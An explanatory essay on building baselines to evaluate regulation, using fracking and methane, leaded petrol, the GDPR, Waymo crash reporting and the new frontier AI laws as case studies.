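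$$\frac{10 \times 20}{2000} = 0.1 \text{ milligrams per litre.}$$

If natural levels vary from home to home with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of that average is $5/\sqrt{2000} \approx 0.11$, so the effect is smaller than the noise. With an earlier sample from each home, the same ten leaks would be easy to detect, because the level in each of those ten homes would have risen by 20.

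Siegel complained that the Duke team had gone to places with a known gas problem, and said that one must sample "broadly and randomly". Robert Jackson, who led the Duke research, replied that he wanted to understand the minority of cases where something went wrong. Both positions are reasonable, since sampling around Dimock can show that gas wells sometimes leak into drinking water, but it takes broad sampling to show that they usually don't.

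At least one study tested the same water wells before and after drilling. The study, by the Center for Rural Pennsylvania, covered 48 wells and found no significant relationship between methane and distance from drilling, according to *Methane in Pennsylvania water wells unrelated to Marcellus shale fracturing*, an Oil & Gas Journal article with co-authors from the gas industry. The design was right, but the sample was very small. If drilling contaminated one water well in a hundred, a sample of 48 would have about a 62 percent chance of including no contaminated wells ($0.99^{48} \approx 0.62$).

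### A baseline that belongs to the company

Siegel's paper disclosed that Chesapeake had provided the data, but not that Chesapeake had paid him or that one of his co-authors, Bert Smith, had worked for the company during part of the study. After InsideClimate News asked about this, the journal published a long correction, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Undisclosed industry funding prompts correction of fracking paper* (2015). Siegel said he had no hidden agenda. In Enslin's *Syracuse Professor Throws Cold Water on Fracking Debate* (2015), an article from Siegel's university, he says that neither the university nor the journal had found fault with his original statement. The article puts his fee at about a month's summer salary.

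The company's control of the evidence matters more than the fee. Chesapeake decided which homes to sample and how, and which scientists could see the results. Jackson said he had offered to help analyse the data and the company never replied. He also objected to the contractors' methods. They took water at the tap, sometimes after household treatment, and collected the gas in an upturned bottle, a technique he considers unreliable and that the USGS doesn't use. Siegel answered that the contractors had followed Pennsylvania's guidance and that sampling at the tap would not have lowered the readings much.

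Another gas company, Cabot, tested water before drilling in northeastern Pennsylvania and found methane in more than 78 percent of the wells, whereas Chesapeake's contractors found it in only a quarter of their samples. The geology, the sampling technique or the lowest concentration each laboratory reported could explain the difference. Researchers would have to find out why the results differed before combining the two datasets. *Evaluation of Methane Sources in Groundwater in Northeastern Pennsylvania* (2013), which examined results from 1,701 water wells in Susquehanna County, shows that company data can still be useful. Methane in those wells was more closely related to whether a well was in a valley than to whether it was near gas production.

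The companies had a legal reason to collect all this. Since 1984, Pennsylvania law has presumed that a gas driller is responsible if a nearby water supply becomes polluted soon after drilling. One defence is to show that the pollution predated the drilling. A company therefore wants a "before" sample from every neighbour, but it has no such reason to take an "after" sample from neighbours who haven't complained. A later paper by Siegel and co-authors, including a Chesapeake manager, used more than 21,000 of these samples. Enslin writes that the paper found the same water quality before and after shale development. But samples taken before drilling can't show how drilling later affected the water wells they came from.

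*Researchers develop affordable, less-intensive methane detection protocol* reports that Penn State researchers screened 20,751 samples from Pennsylvania for chemical signs that methane had arrived recently, and made the datasets public for the first time. Only 17 samples, fewer than one in a thousand, showed such signs. This is reassuring, but it is not a contamination rate for homes near gas wells, because many of the samples came from places where nobody had yet drilled.

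Colorado dealt with the problem through its Rule 609, which applied to new wells from May 2013. A company had to sample up to four water sources within half a mile before drilling, again six to twelve months after completing the well, and once more five to six years after. If the water contained more than 1 milligram of methane per litre, the laboratory also had to analyse the methane's isotopes. The companies paid for the sampling, but the state set the methods and put the results in a public database. The rule came late, since Colorado already had tens of thousands of wells, and lighter requirements applied in the Greater Wattenberg Area, the state's busiest drilling region. AI companies also hold most of the evidence about what their systems could do before a law applied. Colorado's rule shows that a regulated company can do the measuring while the state decides what to measure and who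 sees the results.

### Lead in blood, 1976 to 1980

Refiners used to add lead to petrol to make engines run more smoothly. In the mid-1970s, new American cars began to carry catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so sales of unleaded petrol grew as people replaced their cars. The EPA was also limiting how much lead refiners could use. According to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign group's database, lead in petrol fell by 50 percent between 1976 and 1980.

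During the same four years, the federal government carried out its second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES II). Staff took mobile clinics to 64 places around the country, examined a random sample of the population and, among other things, measured lead in the blood of nearly 10,000 people. The planners had designed the survey to give a single picture of the nation's health for the whole period, not to judge a policy on petrol. But staff recorded the date of each examination, so researchers could later put the results in chronological order.

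Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1983 that average blood lead fell by 5.4 micrograms per decilitre, or about 37 percent, between February 1976 and February 1980. This implies a drop from roughly 14.6 to 9.2.

Annest's team then looked for explanations other than petrol. They found no evidence that the laboratory's readings had drifted downwards. The order of the clinics' stops was a harder problem, because people examined in 1980 lived in different places from those examined in 1976. If the later stops happened to be in cleaner towns, blood lead would have seemed to fall when it hadn't. The team adjusted for region, season, income, how urban each place was, age, sex and race, and the decline remained. Changes in lead from paint or food also seemed unlikely to explain it, but blood lead was strongly correlated with the amount of lead in petrol.

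Correlation between two falling series is weak evidence by itself, since almost anything that declined in the late 1970s would correlate with blood lead. There was also no comparison group, because nearly everyone in the country was breathing the exhaust. Shorter movements shared by the two series strengthened the evidence, since both petrol lead and blood lead tended to rise in summer, when Americans drive more.

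NHANES II was much more persuasive than Chesapeake's data, even though Chesapeake had more water samples than the survey had blood lead measurements. The survey's staff had chosen people at random, although about a quarter of those selected were never examined. They had also settled the sampling plan and laboratory methods before anyone knew that the results would matter to oil refiners. The data belonged to a statistical agency with nothing to gain from either answer.

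The EPA soon used the results. In 1982 it considered loosening the limits on lead for some refiners but tightened them instead. When refiners challenged the decision in court, the survey was part of the EPA's evidence. In March 1985 the agency ordered a much deeper cut, from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.1 grams by January 1986. To estimate the benefits, its economists used the NHANES II data to calculate how far children's blood lead would fall for a given cut in petrol lead.

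The survey then served as a baseline for that decision too. When the government repeated it between 1988 and 1991, average blood lead was 2.8 micrograms per decilitre, compared with 12.8 for 1976 to 1980 as a whole. Not all of that 78 percent fall was due to changes in petrol, because food manufacturers were also phasing out cans sealed with lead solder during the 1980s.

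## The EU's data protection law: tracking was measured beforehand, privacy harm was not

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, the EU adopted it in April 2016, and companies had to comply from 25 May 2018. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that it built on a 1995 directive. A company needs a legal basis, such as a person's consent, to collect or use personal data, which includes the identifiers in browser cookies. People can ask to see, correct or delete the data a company holds about them. Companies must report data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours, and fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The law also applies to companies outside the EU that serve people in it.

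Researchers have since learned a good deal about what happened to websites, apps and company profits, because records of all three began before 2018. There was no comparable record of the harm people suffer when companies lose, sell or misuse their data.

### What outsiders could already record

When someone opens a web page, their browser usually also fetches material from other companies, such as adverts, videos and visitor counters. Many of these companies recognise the browser by a cookie, a small file stored on the user's device, and can follow the person from site to site. Anyone who runs a browser can see these connections, so researchers can program one to visit thousands of sites and log every outside company it contacts. They can repeat this process, called a web crawl, a month later. Unlike the EPA's scientists at a drilling site, they don't need the owner's permission.

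Two other sources existed before the law. Some firms estimate website traffic partly from panels of people who install a browser extension that reports the sites they visit. App stores have a public page for each app, and firms such as AppBrain had been counting the apps for years.

### Privacy notices and trackers

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, crawled the 500 most visited sites in each of the 28 EU countries, 6,759 sites in all, at least monthly from January to October 2018. Between January and the end of May, the share of sites with a privacy policy rose from 79.6 to 84.5 percent, and the share with a cookie notice rose from 46.1 to 62.1 percent. But the average site used 3.5 outside tracking services in January, and that number had not changed significantly by June.

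The researchers kept to the sites on the January lists, which was wise because a country's May list shared, on average, only 387 of its 500 sites with its January list. They also recorded how many sites used an encrypted connection by default. That share rose from 59.9 percent in December 2017 to 80.2 percent in November 2018. The monthly figures show a steady climb of about 1.9 points a month, with a somewhat larger step of 3.9 points around the deadline for complying with the GDPR, which requires companies to secure personal data. With only the first and last figures, one might credit the law with the whole rise.

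The crawls began only four months before the law applied, too late to show what companies had done since 2016, so the team also collected older copies of the policies from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Half of the sites updated their policies in the last month before the deadline. But the average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,044 in March 2018 and 3,603 by late May, so more than 60 percent of the growth came before the final two months. Some of that earlier growth may not be real, because the switch from archived copies to the team's own crawls seems to have caused a series break in December 2017.

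In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) did find a drop in tracking, by measuring much closer to the deadline. During 2018 they crawled more than 27,000 sites through a connection that appeared to come from a user in France, and counted each site's ties to outside technology companies (vendors). One week after the deadline these ties were down 15 percent, and three quarters of the fall came in a two-day window around the deadline. Sites tended to keep Google and Facebook and drop smaller vendors, so vendor market concentration rose 17 percent. By the end of 2018 both figures had returned to their old levels, although ties to advertising vendors were still down 6 percent. Degeling's team compared January with June and counted only services that a common ad blocker would stop, which may be why they missed the drop.

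Websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, so the law may have had a lasting effect even though vendor numbers recovered. Suppose a site had 20 vendors in both May and December 2018. If it would have had 22 by December without the law, the law had reduced its vendors by 9 percent. If it would have stayed at 20 anyway, the law's effect had vanished. Johnson's team had too short a series to project a trend, so they relied mainly on the first week. Christian Peukert's team used public crawl data that began early enough for an interrupted time series, but the crawls recorded what a user in the United States would see. The team could therefore detect the GDPR's effect only where sites also changed what they did for Americans.

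### A million missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studies 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the main store for Android phones. No public catalogue of the store existed, so the researchers built one. They started with a partial list, looked up each app, added any similar apps the store suggested, and repeated this until the only additions were new releases. The list was stable by July 2016, and from then until 2019 they checked every app once a quarter.

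The store had about 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a million of them during 2018. The number of new apps per quarter fell by about half. Janßen's team attributed both changes to the GDPR and estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the value they got from apps.

Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. Google had announced stricter technical requirements in December 2017, and in 2018 it began the first large removal of outdated apps in the store's ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day nearly two months before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store saw no comparable drop. Janßen's team had good baseline data on the number of apps but not on why each one disappeared, and only Google has full records of its own removals.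 But in a survey of 650 German developers that Janßen's team ran in 2019, one in seven said they had withdrawn apps because of the law.

The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to causes other than the law, because new releases in Apple's store also fell by about half. But in both stores the decline began in 2017, before the law applied. Janßen's team had predicted an early decline, because developers deciding whether to build a new app have to consider laws that will apply later, whereas owners of existing apps can wait until a law applies before deciding whether to withdraw them. The early decline may be an anticipation effect, but it would look much the same if the app market had been becoming saturated. A longer baseline, starting before the EU adopted the law in 2016, would have helped to distinguish the two.

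### When a law changes the measurements

Many websites use software from Adobe to count visits, page views and sales. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a literature review, reports that Samuel Goldberg and colleagues found a fall of about 12 percent in these recorded figures after the GDPR. But visitors who refuse consent drop out of Adobe's data even if they browse and buy exactly as before. Estimates of how many people refuse range from about 5 to 15 percent, so refusals alone might account for the whole fall. Goldberg's team could only estimate that the real loss of page views and online sales was at least 0.5 percent. The shops' own sales records would have been a useful second measure, because they include sales to customers who refused tracking.

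Counts of data breaches have the same problem, as Johnson points out, because the GDPR also made companies look for breaches and report them.

### No clean comparison group

The GDPR took effect in every EU country at once, so most researchers have compared Europe with the United States or other countries outside the EU. But *From Regulation to Engineering* (2026) notes that American companies also changed their systems in response, even where the law didn't bind them. Multinationals often apply EU-level protections everywhere because running one system is simpler, according to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026). If the law reduces the number of trackers on European sites from 20 to 17 and, indirectly, on American sites from 20 to 19, difference-in-differences gives an effect of −2 when the true effect in Europe is −3. The same difficulty will arise with AI companies that apply one policy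 worldwide.

Some researchers found partial solutions. Guy Aridor and colleagues studied travel companies that ran a separate website for each country, so it was clear which sites the law covered. They limited the comparison group to countries in the northern hemisphere, so that both groups would be booking holidays at the same time of year. Goldberg's team compared each website with itself a year earlier, which avoids the spillover but assumes that the two years would have followed the same course without the law.

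A company's location is also a poor guide to how strongly the law affects it. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that sites with a few European visitors cut more vendors than sites with many. They suspect this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risks a large fine to earn very little European income. A good baseline would therefore include the share of each site's visitors who live in the EU.

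Regulators issued no fines over website tracking until December 2020, when the French regulator, CNIL, fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over their use of cookies. Studies whose data end in 2018 or 2019 therefore measure how websites responded before regulators enforced the law against them.

### Harm that nobody had counted

CNIL has tried to estimate one benefit of the law. CNIL's *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025) puts the losses from identity theft that the GDPR prevented in the EU, just by making companies tell people about breaches, at between €585 million and €1.4 billion. The calculation is essentially

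$$\text{losses prevented} = L \times e,$$

where $L$ is the total loss from identity theft and $e$ is the fraction by which notification reduces it. For $L$, CNIL combined a 2015 survey, in which about 8 percent of people in the EU had been victims, with a separate survey of what victims lost. For $e$ it borrowed two results, 2.5 and 6.1 percent, from earlier research on breach-notification laws, which American states had begun to adopt in the early 2000s. The published figures imply a total loss of about €23.4 billion, and 2.5 and 6.1 percent of that are €585 million and €1.4 billion.

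The calculation doesn't use data on how common identity theft was in Europe after May 2018, so the result would be the same if identity theft had doubled. CNIL calls the figure preliminary and complains about the lack of data. As an example, it cites two estimates of what cybercrime costs France, €2 billion and €119 billion.

A survey repeated every year from before 2016 would have been better, but it would have had to be enormous. Suppose the law really did cut identity theft by 6.1 percent, which would lower the share of victims from 8 to about 7.5 percent. With the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, the number of people needed in each survey is

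$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.08 \times 0.92 + 0.0751 \times 0.9249)}{(0.08 - 0.0751)^2} \approx 47{,}000.$$

Detecting a 2.5 percent cut in identity theft would take a survey of about 285,000 people. The EU's regular opinion surveys interview roughly 1,000 people per country, fewer than 30,000 in all. Reimbursement records might have been more practical. CNIL reports that companies and insurers reimburse about 70 percent of losses from identity theft, so they presumably have files on many cases. If regulators had asked for these files in a common format before the law, researchers would have had a count with no sampling error, although it would have missed victims who never claimed.

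Identity theft is also easier to measure than other privacy harms, because its harm can be expressed in money. It is much less clear how to measure the harm of being profiled or manipulated, or of having an illness exposed. Johnson describes two surveys that asked people directly about privacy. Polish students, surveyed before the law applied, valued four of its new rights at a combined €6.50 a month. Norwegian students, surveyed each year from 2018 to 2020, became no more aware of privacy and felt no more in control of their data. Each survey measured one small group's opinions about privacy rather than harm.

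### Why the published evidence leans towards costs

Companies file accounts every year, so researchers could compare profits before and after 2018 without having planned to. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente found that the GDPR reduced technology companies' profits by about 2.1 percent but not their sales. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that studies like this one show no privacy benefit because that benefit is "not measured in firm accounts". It adds that companies lobby against costs that appear in their accounts, while nobody lobbies for benefits that don't. At a conference reported in CNIL's *Event “GDPR: What Economic Impact?”* (2025), the economist Andrea Renda warned of a "lamp post effect", in which researchers study only what somebody has already measured. Johnson, whose own work is mostly on costs, concedes that the literature has perhaps neglected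 the law's intended effects.

Mert Demirer and colleagues used a cloud provider's records to show that by 2020 European companies stored 26 percent less data than American ones, relative to the trend before the law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists this reduction among the law's costs, while Johnson counts it as one of the few objective gains in privacy.

In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review of the evidence, Martin and von Grafenstein (2026) doubt that the GDPR caused the difference at all. The gap was widest among manufacturers, which have no obvious reason to hold more personal data than software firms, and an AI boom was driving up American demand for cloud services in the same years. They also agree with Kollnig and Binns about the missing apps. They conclude that tracking fell sharply in May 2018 and largely recovered within 6 to 18 months, leaving a small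 reduction. Several studies estimate that website visits, advertising revenue and online sales fell by 5 to 15 percent. Martin and von Grafenstein think these estimates are probably too high because of the people who refused consent.

As defenders of the GDPR correctly point out, the law may have had benefits even though evidence of them is missing. But this doesn't show that it did, and critics can make the same argument about drawbacks. Martin and von Grafenstein make it about medical research. They found many complaints about the law but little systematic data, and they still think it would be surprising if the GDPR were not obstructing such research.

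They conclude overall that the law has significantly harmed innovation in Europe. Some of their most striking support comes from annual surveys by BitKom, a German digital industry association. In every year since 2020, at least 56 percent of the companies that responded said the GDPR had caused innovation projects to fail or stopped them from starting. BitKom first asked the question in 2019, so there is no figure from before the law, and it asks companies to judge the cause for themselves. The research institute ZEW also surveys German firms every year, but it asks about their actual innovations, and its data begin well before the law. Economists who used the surveys from 2011 to 2020 found no fall in total innovation, only a small shift in its type. Sales of entirely new products fell 0.9 percent, while sales of products new only to the firm rose 1.8 percent.

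## Driverless cars: crash reports, miles driven and the human comparison

Crashes are far easier to count than losses of privacy, and American regulators began collecting crash reports on driverless cars while few were on the road. But the federal government asked companies to report only crashes, not miles driven. Outsiders can therefore calculate a national crash rate only for companies that choose to publish their mileage, which in practice means Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

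### The Standing General Order

In June 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting. It served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Only companies named in the order have to report. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, at least under certain conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road.

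The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to crashes on public roads if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it handed control to a human at the last moment. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes of these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below $1,000, they need to report only if the automated car was the sole vehicle involved or struck something. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

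Before June 2025, the deadline for reporting serious crashes was one day, and automated driving systems had no $1,000 threshold, so companies had to report almost any contact that caused damage. One report concerned a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged 78 percent of them too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police.

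The new threshold causes a series break. Suppose a company's cars have 100 crashes a year before and after the amendment. In 10 of them, the company's car hits something, and in the other 90, another vehicle hits the company's car. If 50 of those 90 cause less than $1,000 of damage and meet no other trigger, the company now reports 50 crashes instead of 100. Its reported crashes fall by half, and the share in which its car hit something doubles from 10 to 20 percent, although the driving has not changed.

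A few months of reporting under both versions of the order would have shown how large the break was. Without that overlap, a researcher who wants to apply the new threshold to old reports has to guess the cost of the damage from the companies' descriptions, which are often partly redacted and may say only "minor damage". Crashes with an air bag deployment had to be reported under both versions, so they make a more continuous series. Injury crashes are almost as consistent, but under the order's current wording, a sore neck no longer triggers a report by itself unless it leads to a hospital trip.

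### Why crash counts need miles

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that publishes the data, warns that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Without mileage, crash counts can be misleading. For example, Teoh and colleagues found 16 driverless Waymo crashes in 2023 that a person might have reported to the police, and 47 in 2024. But Waymo drove more than four times as far in 2024, so its rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles.

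Crash counts also can't show which company is safer. By the same standard, Waymo had 64 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, and its competitor Cruise had 41. But a state regulator did collect mileage from both companies in San Francisco. Using those figures, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise crashed much more often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, and Waymo less often. Counts for Level 2 systems are also affected by whether cars send crash data to their manufacturer. Some don't, so a carmaker may report few crashes because it doesn't know about the others.

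Researchers can answer some questions without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, automated cars were the striking vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. The method uses how often a car is struck as a stand-in for how much it drives. It can show that automated cars rarely run into the car in front, but not how often they crash overall.

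Jang also found that companies fill in the same form differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, and Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "None" gets 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, all but one of them Waymo's.

### Building the human baseline

Police were recording crashes and highway agencies were estimating miles driven long before the first robotaxi. Researchers therefore had a baseline for human drivers, but they had to adjust it in several ways.

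Many drivers never report their crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police don't hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, so 68 recorded crashes imply about 100 in total. Waymo corrects its human benchmark for injury crashes by this percentage. Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the automated cars' data. They reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then excluded those that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or happened while a person was driving. For each of the 736 that remained, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They answered yes or maybe for 159.

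The human and robotaxi crash rates must also count the same thing. When two human drivers collide, police records show one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look about 75 percent worse than them.

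Place matters even more. Waymo and the IIHS team both used human crashes from the areas where Waymo operates and left out freeways, where its driverless cars did not carry the public during most of the period. Waymo also weights the benchmark by where its cars drive within each city:

$$B = \sum_k w_k h_k$$

Here $h_k$ is the human crash rate in small area $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. If people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each, their average is 4. For a fleet that drives 80 percent of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the right benchmark is $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 2 = 5.2$.

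These choices can change the baseline severalfold. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS study's is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of it probably comes from geography, since the IIHS study averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts its cars serve. Waymo's crash rate also differs between the two analyses, because the IIHS study excluded minor incidents. Both analyses still find that Waymo's rate in San Francisco is lower than the human benchmark, by 90 percent in Waymo's analysis and 76 percent in the IIHS study.

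### What the comparisons found

Waymo's researchers published the first large comparisons in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. As Jang recounts, Kusano and colleagues found in 2024 that Waymo's cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers in 7.1 million driverless miles. In 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. A peer-reviewed study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property damage claims and no injury claims.

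The IIHS study is more independent. It compared crash rates over about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places and years. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a ratio of 0.32 (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For nonfatal injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo's overall crash rate was lower than the human rate in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, but 3 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes.

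Waymo's newest analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers at the benchmark rate. Chance variation in Waymo's crash count alone would put the reduction between roughly 80 and 85 percent, so the benchmark is now a bigger source of uncertainty. For instance, without the benchmark's correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74 percent.

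### Objections and replies

Waymo supplies both the mileage and the crash reports, and even the IIHS team had to rely on Waymo's mileage. Waymo replies that the law requires it to report crashes, and that it publishes its mileage and the identifier of each crash so that others can repeat the calculation. Repeating the calculation doesn't verify the mileage, but Waymo would have to be overstating it more than fivefold for its injury rate to match the human benchmark. The crash descriptions are a more realistic worry. Jang used a language model to determine from them which car had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the damage recorded on the form indicated that the automated car had struck the other car, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes this to how companies describe their crashes.

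Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. Weighting the benchmark by location partly answers the objection. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. Nobody has figures for how far people drive on roads with each speed limit, so researchers can't tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from using slower streets.

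In about half of those Waymo crashes, the car was empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Counting air bag deployments helps with this problem, because Waymo's air bags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes with an air bag deployment in any vehicle were also 82 percent less frequent than in the human benchmark, which is not corrected for unreported crashes. This is probably the strongest result in Waymo's favour.

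Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crash involvements. If Waymo's true rate were half that, it would average three, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone and combines them with serious injuries, for a combined rate 95 percent below the benchmark.

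### Leaving the freeways

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101, although the company had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a separate incident in which a car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in other states but kept driving on city streets.

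Suppose that a researcher later wants to know whether Waymo's driving became safer after the bar, and has only total crashes and total miles. The following numbers are invented:

| | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: city streets | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |
| Before: freeways | 40 | 8 | 0.20 |
| Before: all roads | 100 | 56 | 0.56 |
| After: city streets only | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |

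The overall rate rises by 43 percent, from 0.56 to 0.80, because the average no longer includes the safest miles. The cars drive just as well on city streets as before. If Waymo had also cut its crash rate on city streets by a tenth, to 0.72, the overall rate would still have risen by 29 percent. If mileage and crashes were recorded by road type, the researcher could compare the city-street rates before and after and see the improvement.

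In the table, Waymo's crashes fall from 56 to 48 when it stops making the freeway trips. If it instead drove all 40 million miles on city streets, it would have 80 crashes. Some passengers would presumably drive themselves on the freeway, so a full evaluation of whether the bar reduced harm would have to include their crashes too.

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it can't show how safe the cars were there before the ban. The federal crash reports would also omit the problem that the DMV acted on, cars driving into construction zones, unless the cars hit something. These near misses need to be recorded separately.

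In comments to NHTSA in April, IIHS (2026) asked the agency to require every company to report mileage by month and location. Its study also recommends separating driverless from supervised miles. The freeway example is a good reason to require road type as well. Companies could supply it easily because their cars continuously record their location, but nobody else could reconstruct it later. Reports of harm from other AI systems also lack a measure of use.

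### Disengagements

For years, California required companies testing automated cars to report their annual miles and their "disengagements". A disengagement occurs when the technology fails or when safety requires the test driver to take control. This measure is weak because each company decides when safety required the driver to take control.

Suppose two companies each test their cars for 100,000 miles, and each company's test drivers take over from the self-driving system 100 times. One company reports all 100 takeovers, or one per 1,000 miles. The other replays each event in a simulator, concludes that 95 would have ended harmlessly and reports only 5, or one per 20,000 miles. The second company looks twenty times better even though the cars are identical. It could also improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous.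 Companies have much less room to interpret a crash in which an air bag deployed.

The California DMV didn't require these reports for cars operating under deployment permits, so the series left out commercial robotaxi services. New state rules adopted in April 2026 replace the series with reports of particular incidents. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the new measures. Hard braking could be a useful precursor if the state specifies how much deceleration counts. Ending the old series does little harm to comparisons between companies. However, a company that had kept its own definition constant might have shown a meaningful trend, and a year of reporting under both systems would have preserved it.

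## The AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU: what can be compared with what

Researchers could compare Waymo's cars with millions of human drivers who used the same streets but weren't subject to the robotaxi rules. Laws on advanced AI don't allow as good a comparison, because they apply to a handful of companies, and each company sells largely the same models everywhere.

### Who the laws cover

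The three American state laws are close copies of one another. They apply to frontier developers, companies that train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls these thresholds "materially identical". The EU's AI Act sets its computing threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold based on their capabilities.

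| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same, plus registration every two years | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027 (disclosure); 1 January 2028 (framework and audit) |
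| EU, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document models; above the line, also assess risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

The state laws mainly address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Hopefully no such incidents will happen before or after the laws take effect, so studies will have to rely on precursors, such as how companies test their models, how the models behave, or how often smaller incidents happen.

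### Which baselines are still open

California's window for collecting baseline data before its law took effect has closed. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, dates the law's enactment to 29 September 2025, three months before it took effect. But companies had much earlier warning. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of academics for advice on what to do instead. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared as a draft in March 2025 and in final form that June. It recommended more disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting, and it mentioned that legislators in New York and Illinois were considering published safety protocols and annual audits. Companies could have started preparing at any point in this period, so a baseline free of anticipation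 effects would have to begin before the debate over SB 1047.

The period before companies had duties under the EU's law has also ended, but measurements from August 2025 to August 2026 can still serve as a baseline for the effect of enforcement, because companies had duties that year that the Commission could not yet enforce. That effect may be substantial, given how long European regulators took to fine anyone over website tracking under the GDPR.

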